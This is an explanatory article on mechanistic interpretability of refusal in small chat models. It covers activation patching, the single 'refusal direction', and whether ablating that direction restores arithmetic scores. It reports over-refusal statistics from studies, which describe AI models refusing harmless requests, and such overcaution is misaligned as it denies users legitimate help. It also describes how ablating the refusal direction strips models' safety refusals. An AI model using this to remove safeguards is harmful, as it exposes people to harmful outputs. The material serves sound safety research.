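# Refusal circuits in small language models, and whether ablating them restores lost capabilities

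## Refusal, ablation and what it means for a capability to be lost

A chat model refuses when it declines to carry out a request. Developers train models to refuse requests that could lead to harm, and this training can have side effects. Some models start to refuse harmless requests as well, which researchers call false refusal or over-refusal. Some also score lower on arithmetic or programming tests after the training. If a small model gets worse at these tasks after learning to refuse, does switching off the parts of it that produce refusals restore the skill?

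Whether ablating refusal restores a lost capability depends on why the score fell. The model may still have the skill but not show it because it refuses, or training may have changed the weights the skill relied on. The experiment can also mislead, because switching off part of a model can break things that worked before.

False refusal alone can be common enough to distort a test. If a model refuses a third of the questions, its score is a poor measure of what it can do. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts) on 250 harmless prompts worded to look dangerous, before and after training the models on example answers. The share of prompts refused rose from 6.0% to 59.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.4% to 36.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 17.2% to 62.4% for Qwen3-8B. The starting figures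 may be a little low because the count relied on stock refusal phrases, which models use less reliably before this training.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token in the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

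*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream equals the token's initial vector plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have added, though a rescaling step before each layer complicates this slightly. Because each contribution is one term in a sum, a researcher can delete or replace that term and let the rest of the model run as usual.

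Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the residual streams of earlier tokens and writing into the stream of the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total. The MLP works on one position at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of attention bringing "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same token's stream, where an MLP combines them into a representation of the landmark.

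The MLP expands the incoming vector into a longer list of numbers, then projects that list back down to the size of the stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Neurons are natural to study because each one has a single value on each token and a fixed effect on the stream, scaled by that value.

Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so different pieces of information overlap in the same numbers. Researchers separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild an activation (the value of some internal part on a given input) as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and a good one is active on a single recognisable kind of text, such as legal language or Python loops. "Component" can then mean any internal part that a researcher can change separately,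 whether a layer, a head, a neuron, a feature or a direction.

A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers. Nguyen and colleagues compared three versions of post-training on the same base models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In the reasoning version, the examples first explain why a request is safe or harmful. In preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. All three can change any weight in the model, so the same training run can make a model worse at arithmetic and more likely to refuse through changes to entirely separate components.

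### Activation patching

To find which components produce refusal, researchers change them one at a time and watch the output. The standard method is activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, and for refusal it goes like this:

1. Choose a harmful request that the model refuses and a harmless request that it answers, as similar in wording as possible.
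2. Run the model on the harmless request and store the activation of the component under study.
3. Run the model on the harmful request, but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one. All later layers recompute from there.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from refusal towards compliance.
5. Repeat for the other components and for many pairs of requests.

The close match in wording matters because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If one request is in English and the other in Italian, patching will detect the parts of the model that track language.

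For the fourth step Nguyen and colleagues take the logit of the most probable refusal token minus the logit of the most probable compliance token. Call this the refusal score. They then put the effect of a patch on a common scale:

effect = (patched − source) / (target − source)

Here "source" is the score on the harmful request and "target" is the score on the harmless one. (Heimersheim and Nanda use "source" for the run that supplies the activation, which is the harmless run here, so the word means opposite things in the two papers.)

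Suppose the refusal score is +4 on the harmful request, −2 on the harmless one and +1 on the harmful request after patching. The effect is (1 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = −3 / −6 = 0.5, so the patch moved the model halfway from refusing to complying. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means the score matches the harmless run. A negative value means the patch strengthened refusal.

The model in this example still refuses at a logit difference of +1, but the refusal token is only about 2.7 times as probable as the compliance token (e¹), down from about 55 times (e⁴). A researcher who only counted refusals would record no change and might discard a component that accounts for half the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend logit differences for exploratory work. They warn that pass-or-fail measures can hide components that fall short of a threshold and attribute the whole effect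 to whichever one happens to cross it. Probabilities have a milder version of the same fault, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can pull both logits together, which looks like progress towards the other answer.

#### Necessary and sufficient components

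Researchers can test whether a component is necessary for refusal by copying its activations from a run on a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one. Copying in the other direction tests whether the component is sufficient to cause refusal. A component can pass one test and fail the other. If a model refuses only when one head signals a dangerous subject and another signals a request for instructions, removing either head stops the refusal, so both are necessary but neither is sufficient. If two heads can each trigger refusal alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, and a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

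Something close to the redundant case occurs in real models. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often use as a test bed, some heads copy the correct name into a sentence, and backup heads take over when those fail. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found that patching gave the main heads an effect of only 0.14, against 0.74 for the backups. When the researchers accounted for the interaction, partly by holding later components at their normal values so that they could not compensate, the main heads had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Self-repair is usually partial, however. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which it made up for about 70% of what the ablation had removed, so the original component's effect was still visible, but smaller.

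If a researcher removes some refusal components and the arithmetic score stays low, backup components may have kept producing refusals. The low score is not evidence about the model's arithmetic ability until someone checks that the refusals stopped.

#### A cheap approximation

Exact patching is slow. Testing every head in Llama-3.1-8B on 256 pairs of prompts would take 1,024 × 256 = 262,144 patched runs. Attribution patching replaces these with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the refusal score changes as an activation changes, and multiplies it by the difference between the two activations:

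estimated change ≈ (target activation − source activation) · gradient of the refusal score

One backward pass computes the gradients for all of a model's components, so each pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly from one activation to the other, and often it doesn't. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated with exact effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were roughly twice the true size. Their method still recovered known circuits better overall than the slower technique they tested it against, which suggests that a rough ranking is often good enough. The estimate can fail badly where the score is locally flat, because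 a gradient near zero makes an important connection look unimportant. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the usual repair, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues use attribution patching to shortlist components, then patch the top ones exactly. They caution that even the sign of an estimated effect can be wrong, so a component that appears to promote refusal may actually suppress it.

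### Circuits and faithfulness

A list of important components is a candidate circuit: a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Faithfulness is the usual test. The researcher keeps the circuit, ablates everything else and asks how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

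A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with all its components ablated. The threshold for an acceptable value is a matter of convention. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, accepted the smallest circuit that kept 85% of the full model's performance. Values above 1 are possible because some components suppress a behaviour, and a circuit that omits them will outperform the whole model.

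High faithfulness shows that a circuit can support a behaviour, but not whether the intact model depends on that circuit. Researchers therefore also run the reverse test by ablating the circuit itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls this test completeness, where removing a complete circuit should harm the behaviour about as much as ablating the whole model.

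Neither test shows whether the circuit does anything else, which is the main issue for refusal and arithmetic. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore add a specificity score, which is the damage that removing a circuit does to its own task minus the average damage it does to other tasks. They tested it on five tasks, including two-digit addition, in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On four of the five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads picked by one popular gradient method disrupted the intended task about as much as removing those picked by the best methods. But on three of the five, the method's specificity score was negative, meaning that removing its heads damaged the other tasks more on average than the intended one. Refusal was not among the tasks, but a set of heads that stops refusal when removed may likewise consist largely of general-purpose parts.

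Comparing a circuit with chance also helps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. The equivalent for refusal is a matched control, in which the researcher also ablates random components of the same kind, number, layer and activation size.

### Kinds of ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. This is simple, but the activation may never be zero in normal use, and in that case later layers receive an input unlike any in training. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many prompts, which keeps what the component always contributes and removes what varies from prompt to prompt.

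Critics of mean ablation argue that an average can itself be an unnatural value, and that removing variation may hurt a model in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends the method by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. If that is right, a score that rises after ablation deserves more trust than one that falls. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers have found heads that consistently lower performance on a task, so disrupting them improves it. A rise after ablation can come from removing such a head, whether or not it has anything to do with refusal.

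Directional ablation leaves the component in place and removes a single direction from a vector. Researchers often apply it to the refusal direction, which runs from the mean activation on harmless requests to the mean activation on harmful ones. For a vector x and a direction r of length 1, the result is

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The product r·x measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from x. For example, if x = (2, 3) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then r·x = 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. Subtracting 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88) from x gives x′ = (−0.16, 0.12). Since r·x′ = −0.096 + 0.096 = 0, x′ has no component along r.

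In this example the operation removes nearly all of x, because x points almost exactly along r. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and one direction usually accounts for a far smaller share of it. But the operation removes everything along r, regardless of its function. If a model also stores information about quantities along r, ablation removes that too.

Steering adds a fixed multiple of the same direction, x′ = x + αr, where a positive α strengthens whatever r represents and a negative α weakens it. With α = −3.6, steering gives the same result as directional ablation for the vector above, but a vector with a component of 1 along r would end up with a component of −2.6. Ablation removes only the component present on each input, whereas steering shifts every input by the same amount and can push a model into states that it never reaches in ordinary use. A capability loss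 under steering is therefore weaker evidence of shared machinery than a loss under ablation.

### Three things that look like a lost capability

A withheld capability is one that the model still has but does not show because refusal components block it. A trained-away capability has weakened because safety training changed the weights behind it. A capability may also have been intact until a researcher's ablation damaged it. All three cases appear as a drop in test scores, but the expected result of removing the refusal components differs for each.

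| Situation | Replies before ablation | Score after ablating refusal components | Score after ablating matched random components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld | Refusals, evasions or suppressed answers | Returns towards its original level | Little change |
| Trained away | Real attempts that come out wrong | Stays low, even though refusals stop | Little change |
| Damaged by the ablation | As good as before | Falls | Falls too if the damage is general; holds if refusal and the skill share parts |

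An arithmetic experiment that doesn't involve refusal shows what uncovering a masked skill can look like. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model saw sums whose answers were all one too high, and it continued the pattern. When the researchers ablated the attention heads that supplied the extra one, the shifted answers fell to 0% and correct answers rose to 100%. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a version tailored to each prompt all gave the same result. The model had kept its ability to add correctly while the pattern masked it. The parallel with refusal is only partial, because the prompt created this mask and the mask disappears with the prompt. Safety training changes the weights, and it may weaken a skill as well as hide it.

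Withholding can occur without an outright refusal. In the effect known as harm pressure, a refusal signal keeps a correct answer out of the reply. Researchers also measure a fall in reasoning scores after safety training, known as the safety tax. One possible explanation is that the training removed the skill.

The intervention itself can easily damage a model. Nguyen and colleagues steered their models towards refusal and measured accuracy on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% under moderate steering and to 0% when they doubled the strength. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy stayed between 53% and 55%. They conclude that safety and general ability overlap in Llama but are separate in Gemma.

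Llama's score of 0% on MMLU does not measure how much it still knew. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge but still picked an option would score about 25%. A score of 0% means that the model had largely stopped giving usable answers. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall to a collapse of coherence, but since the intervention pushed the model towards refusal, some of the replies may have been refusals.

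The three situations can also occur together, and their effects can cancel out. On a test of 100 problems, for example, ablation might lead the model to correctly answer 20 problems it had refused and to fail 20 it used to get right. The total score would stay the same, and someone looking only at that score would conclude that training had removed the missing skill. Sorting the problems by outcome before and after ablation (refused, attempted and wrong, or right) reveals both changes and takes almost no extra work.

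### Measuring what comes back

The recovery fraction states how much of a lost score an intervention restores:

recovery fraction = (after ablation − before ablation) / (original − before ablation)

"Original" is the model's score before safety training. If a model solved 60% of problems originally, 40% after safety training and 55% once researchers ablated its refusal components, the recovery fraction is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. The fraction should be near 1 if the capability was withheld and near 0 if it was trained away. It is negative if ablation lowers the score further.

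The recovery fraction is easy to overinterpret on its own. If ablating matched random components raises the score from 40% to 43%, then 0.15 of the recovery fraction can be explained without refusal. Ablating the same components in the original model is also a useful check. If its score rises from 60% to 65%, the ablation improves test performance generally, and some of the apparent recovery is unrelated to the safety training. The fraction is also unstable when the original loss was small, because the denominator is then mostly noise.

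How much noise there is depends on the test. Three benchmarks recur in this research:

- GSM8K consists of school word problems in English that take a few steps of basic arithmetic. Its test set has 1,319 problems, so a score of 60% carries a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A year's two papers have 30 questions between them, and a score of 50% on those carries a standard error of about 9 points.
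- MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) asks for short Python functions. The grader runs each function against a few test cases.

A change of three points is therefore worth discussing on GSM8K and amounts to about one question on AIME.

All three report task accuracy, the share of problems solved. Researchers often add perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a fixed piece of text, with lower values being better. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is a sensible check for broad damage but a poor one for the loss of a particular skill. If a model gives each token in a 200-token worked solution a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1.11. If the probability of the final answer, a single token, then drops to 0.01, perplexity rises only to 1.14, even though the model almost never gets the answer right.

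Errors also compound when a model writes its own solution. If a problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves about 92% of such problems, but at 95% per step it solves only about 66%. An ablation that barely affects how well a model predicts ordinary text can therefore still greatly reduce its accuracy on GSM8K.

Output format can also affect scores, because graders accept only a number in a certain place or a function with a certain name. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, graded addition by exact match, so a correct sum inside a sentence would count as an error. Safety training can change how a model formats its answers. The Llama model that Nguyen and colleagues had trained on reasoning chains was asked to answer an algebra question with a single letter, but it wrote a paragraph and named its option at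 the end. Ablation can change the format again, and the score may then rise or fall with no change in mathematical ability. The only dependable safeguard is to read a sample of the replies.

### Why researchers use small models

Most of this work uses models of up to about 9 billion parameters, largely because larger models take more compute to study. Sun counted more than 79,000 connections between components even in Gemma-2-2B, and a thorough study repeats its measurements over hundreds of prompts and many random controls. Small models with public weights also allow the most important comparison for this question, because a researcher can train one base model to refuse in several ways and compare the results with the original. Nguyen and colleagues did all their training on a single graphics processor.

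A small model that solves almost no AIME problems to begin with has no such skill to lose or recover, so the harder tests only work on small models specially trained in reasoning. Results also vary between models of similar size, as they did for Llama and Gemma under steering, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold at larger scales. Repeated runs of the same small model can differ too. When the same team ran one Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) flipped from refusal to compliance. Researchers who report a few points of recovered skill therefore have to show that the change exceeds the variation between runs.

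## One refusal direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in 13 open chat models. Their preview of the work, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), describes an earlier search for a refusal circuit, in which they used activation patching and attribution patching to look for the heads and neurons that contribute to refusal. They found the rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it. One of the project's supervisors later called the single-direction approach a fallback idea that grew out of these partial results.

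The preview suggests that the difficulty may arise because fine-tuning seems to change a model's weights only slightly, nudging activations towards regions that already produce a behaviour instead of building new circuits. A later experiment in the paper is consistent with this explanation. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from four chat models and looked for it in the matching base models, which had only been pre-trained. The base models' activations already lined up with the direction on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Safety training had apparently linked refusal to a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that the base models already represented.

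### Finding and testing the direction

The 13 models come from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Seven have 8 billion or fewer. For each model, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream after each request, just before the model replied. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get the refusal direction, r.

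The difference of means, r, is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Any single activation reflects its prompt's topic, length and wording as well as whether the prompt is harmful. If the harmful requests average (5, 2, 7) and the harmless ones (1, 2, 7), then r = (4, 0, 0), even if individual prompts vary widely in the second and third numbers. That variation averages out only if the two sets are similar in everything but harmfulness. The harmful requests came from safety test sets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so r could also include some difference in subject or style.

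Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate for r. The researchers used 32 more requests of each kind to find the candidate that best suppressed refusal when ablated and also caused refusal when added. They rejected any candidate whose ablation noticeably changed the model's predictions for the first token of its reply to a harmless request. This filter would probably have excluded a direction that overlapped heavily with general ability, so the finding that ablation does little damage to capabilities applies to directions selected partly on that basis.

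To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, the researchers ablated it at every layer and gave each model 100 new harmful requests. Refusals became rare. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added it at one layer and gave the models 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

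An ablated Llama-3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked to, so the ablation did more than block certain words. Ablated models also did not always do what the user asked. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth is round.

Disturbing the model in any way could in principle reduce refusal. To check this, Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, repeated each test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a random direction of the same length. Ablating the fitted direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, while ablating the random one left it at 100%. Adding the fitted direction raised refusal of harmless requests from 16% to 84%, while adding the random one resulted in 9% refusal. A second run with a new sample of prompts gave similar results.

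The random-direction control is stronger for addition than for ablation. Adding a random vector of the same length as the refusal vector changes the residual stream by the same amount. Ablation removes the activation's component along a direction, whatever the vector's length, and in a space of thousands of dimensions that component is usually very small for a random direction. A stricter control would ablate an unrelated direction along which the activations are as large as they are along the refusal direction.

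Leung also tried Gemma 3 1B, but it refused only about 40% of the harmful requests before ablation. He had set a minimum of 50% in advance, so he recorded the model as untestable. The same problem can arise in any study of small models, because ablation can't reduce refusals much in a model that rarely refuses.

### What happened to arithmetic

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on standard tests before and after ablation. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems solved and the change on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

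| Model | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after (%) | Change (points) | TruthfulQA change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.8B | 30.0 | 29.7 | −0.3 | −4.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 11.1 | 10.8 | −0.3 | −5.4 |
| Yi 6B | 40.6 | 39.0 | −1.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.1 | 41.8 | −6.3 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 32.0 | 31.3 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 23.1 | 22.7 | −0.4 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 75.9 | 74.3 | −1.6 | −3.4 |
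| Llama-2 13B | 35.6 | 35.3 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 60.3 | 59.3 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Yi 34B | 65.0 | 65.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 53.0 | 54.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 91.2 | 90.8 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 75.5 | 76.3 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The paper's main text gives scores only for the largest model in each of the five families, and their GSM8K scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. The clearest exception is Qwen 7B, reported in the appendix, which lost 6.3 points. That is about 83 of the 1,319 problems, or 13% of the number it had solved before. The researchers report that this drop and a smaller one on MMLU are statistically significant. The drop doesn't seem to be a trait of the Qwen family, since the next smaller and next larger Qwen models barely changed.

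For most of the other results they conclude that the difference is indistinguishable from noise. How much that rules out depends on the size of the noise. For Gemma 7B, with 32% of the problems right, the standard error is

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 1,319) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. The researchers used 99% confidence intervals, which extend about 3.3 points either side of the original score. Gemma 7B could therefore have lost a tenth of the problems it used to solve and still have counted as unchanged. For Gemma 2B, which solved only 11% to begin with, the interval is about 2.2 points either side, or a fifth of its score. A real gain of two or three points would be just as easy to miss as a loss.

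Both versions of a model answered the same problems, so comparing their answers question by question would be more precise. If only 5% of the answers had switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the change would be about 0.6 points. This calculation requires the number of answers that switched in each direction, but the published results contain only totals.

All seven models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had lower total scores after ablation. If ablation had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would move in the same direction about once in 64 tries. That figure overstates the evidence because the scores aren't independent: the models answered the same questions, and some belong to the same family. Still, the average change among the small models, excluding Qwen 7B, was −0.8 points, which looks more like a slight loss of capability than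 the recovery of a hidden one.

The study also doesn't show whether safety training had weakened the models' arithmetic. Its "before" scores come from chat models that had already been through that training, and it has no scores for the same models just before it. The recovery fraction can't be calculated without those earlier scores. The results can still show whether ablation damages arithmetic in a finished chat model.

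The researchers also ran the benchmarks without the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's, to match a public leaderboard. They had computed the refusal direction from activations on prompts that included those markers. If refusal suppressed a model's arithmetic only in normal chat, this test could miss it, because there might have been no suppression to remove.

The other tests covered general knowledge, school science and common-sense reasoning. None involved programming, so the study does not show whether refusal and coding share components. The 13 models also were not trained to reason at length before answering, a process in which errors compound.

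TruthfulQA is the one test on which every model got worse. Scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points, with an average drop of 4.2 points in the seven small models and 2.0 in the larger ones. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test is close to the kind of content models refuse, because its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. In one of their examples, a question assumes that the government is lying about alien spacecraft. The ordinary Llama-3 8B challenged the premise, while the ablated version called it "the eternal question" and offered reasons why a government might hide the truth.

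Answering that question well includes rejecting its false premise, so ablation here removed something the test rewards. The direction could carry a general wariness, rather than facts about the world, that makes the model refuse in one setting and correct a mistake in another. If so, ablation should do little harm to performance on a word problem about apples or train times, but it might hurt performance on a problem with a false assumption.

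The researchers also measured how well each model predicted text it had written before the intervention. Ablation worsened these predictions much less than steering did. In Gemma 2B, perplexity rose from 1.29 to 1.37 under ablation, but to 2.35 when they subtracted r, which shifts harmless prompts as far as harmful ones. However, perplexity did not reflect the arithmetic loss in Qwen 7B. Ablation raised that model's perplexity from 1.27 to 1.32, a smaller increase than in Gemma 2B, whose GSM8K score hardly changed.

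### One direction or several

Some later work supports the idea of a single direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the requests into 13 other languages and found that a direction taken from English prompts also controlled refusal in them. Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai also worked across languages, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. It is therefore unlikely that r merely reflects English phrasing.

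Those requests were all harmful, but a model can also refuse for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others involved requests that were incomplete, asked for something the model could not do, or treated it as a person. One set consisted of harmless requests worded to sound dangerous.

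The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs in Gemma scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. When they recomputed a direction from a different sample of the same kind of refusal, the two typically scored above 0.95, so sampling error does not explain the differences between kinds. Two random directions in such a large space would score almost exactly 0, so directions that score 0.5 have a good deal in common even though they are clearly different.

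Most of these differences did not show up under steering. When Joad and colleagues added any one of the 11 directions to Gemma at full strength, the model refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. This similarity is weak evidence on its own, since any strong enough push towards refusal brings both rates close to 100%. But at lower strengths the directions also gave much the same trade-off between correct refusals and refusals of harmless requests, although the directions for non-safety refusals took effect more gradually. The one clear exception at full strength was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left the refusal rate at about half, where it had started.

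The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. In a sample of 25 requests, Gemma cited its limits as an AI in every refusal when steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person. When steered along the direction for inappropriate topics, it gave safety or ethical reasons every time.

Ablation showed the differences between the directions more clearly. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. The researchers then built a single direction from prompts of all 11 kinds. On a common set of previously refused requests, ablating this mixed direction stopped 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Ablating the safety direction stopped only 13%, 14% and 2%, respectively. These low figures seem inconsistent with the near-elimination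 of safety refusals, since a set covering every category should include many of them. The mixed direction's result is more informative because it suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a component.

Geometry helps explain why mixing works. Averaging the directions for different kinds of refusal keeps what they share and cancels much of what is specific to each. For example, if 11 directions of length 1 all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other, ablating one of them leaves each of the others at 87% of its original length. The average of all 11 has a similarity of about 0.74 with each direction, so ablating the average leaves each at 67%.

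A small model may decline an arithmetic word problem because it treats the problem as incomplete or beyond its abilities, not because it detects danger. Ablating a direction computed from harmful requests might not remove those refusals, in which case a low score afterward would be weak evidence that the model can't do arithmetic.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang and Miehling, 2026) distinguishes more formally between controlling a behaviour and representing it. It defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to control a behaviour reliably. By this measure, safety refusal is one-dimensional, though several distinct directions control it comparably well. Refusal in general depends more on context and can need a more complex account. One direction can therefore be enough to switch safety refusal on or off, even though the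 model may also represent it elsewhere.

In some small models, ablating a single direction leaves even safety refusal mostly intact. An informal replication from early 2026 tested seven models, using directions computed from pairs of similarly worded requests. After ablation of the best single direction, Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B answered around 90% of harmful requests, but Llama-3.2-1B answered only 21% and Llama-3.2-3B only 15%. Matching the wording made little difference in Qwen 1.8B, which eases the worry about subject and style.

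For Llama-3.2-1B, the replication also ablated a subspace spanned by four directions, and the figure rose from 21% to 36%. This suggests that refusal in that model is low-rank, occupying a few dimensions instead of one. The evidence is weak because another language model did the scoring and most refusals remained in both cases, so the four directions may have been the wrong ones. Still, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B was about 80%, so a method that works on one Llama model may not work on a smaller one.

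### Why zero may be the wrong value

Directional ablation sets an activation's component along r to zero. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that zero has no special meaning along r. Suppose r has length 1, and the component along it averages 5 for harmless requests and 9 for harmful ones. Ablation moves both to 0, which puts a typical harmless request 5 units from its normal position, farther than the 4 units that separate the two averages. Like zero ablation, directional ablation can therefore move activations away from their normal values.

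Their correction puts back the average for harmless requests. If r has length 1 and m is the mean activation on harmless requests, the new activation is

x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

In the example, every activation now has a component of 5 along r. This is mean ablation along a single direction. The name "affine" refers to the constant term at the end, which a linear operation would not have.

Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced strings of meaningless characters under ordinary directional ablation but readable text under the affine version. It is a recurrent network, while the other models in this research are transformers. Marshall and colleagues tested ten models and report such a collapse only for this one. They inspected its activations and found that ablation was a far stronger intervention there than in Llama 2.

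The argument still applies to transformers, because nothing guarantees that harmless prompts sit near zero along r. In the 13 models of the original study, the filter for side effects would have screened out the worst cases, but it checked only the first token of a reply. A displacement too small to affect that token could still cause mistakes over a long calculation, which is one possible explanation for the arithmetic loss in Qwen 7B. Marshall and colleagues measured refusal but not arithmetic, so repeating the GSM8K test with the affine version would help check this explanation. If the loss disappeared, the cause was setting the component along r to an unnatural value of zero, but if it remained, the model probably uses variation along r for arithmetic as well as refusal.

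### Harm or refusal

Arditi and colleagues call r the refusal direction because changing it affects whether the models refuse, but they do not claim that it represents refusal. They note that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or something without a simple name. Their data cannot distinguish these possibilities because the models refused nearly all harmful requests and answered nearly all harmless ones. The difference between the two averages therefore includes everything that differs on average between the groups, both information about whether the request is harmful and the model's preparation to decline.

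Some of the researchers' observations suggest that the direction represents harm. It is already active on harmful requests in base models, before any chat training. When the researchers added it to Gemma 7B, the model's new refusals cited invented dangers, and one described a list of English verbs as illegal and unethical. If the direction mostly represents harm, an ordinary arithmetic problem would hardly activate it, so ablating it would be a poor test of whether refusal training had hidden the model's arithmetic ability.

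## Tracing refusal through attention heads, features and circuits

If recognising harm and declining a request are separate steps, different components may carry them out. Researchers look for those components by tracing the refusal direction back to the heads, neurons and features that write it into the residual stream. This tracing could also show whether the same components are also used for arithmetic or coding, though few of the studies tested that.

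### How much a component writes to the refusal direction

The residual stream is a sum of contributions, so its projection onto the refusal direction is a sum too. If r has length 1, x₀ is the token's initial vector, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the vectors that heads and neurons have added, then

r·x = r·x₀ + r·w₁ + r·w₂ + …

Each term r·w measures how much one component, which adds the vector w, writes along the refusal direction r. Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and three heads add (3, 1), (−1, 2) and (4, −3). Their projections onto r are 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The third head adds the longest vector but writes nothing along r. It could be carrying the numbers in an addition problem, and a search based on projection would miss it.

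A large write along r is a reason to suspect that a component causes refusal, but doesn't prove it. A head might write the same amount on every prompt, which would not help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Later layers might not use the write, or might cancel it. The head might also write along r only because the model has already begun to refuse. Conversely, a head that writes almost nothing along r can still matter if it activates other heads that write along r.

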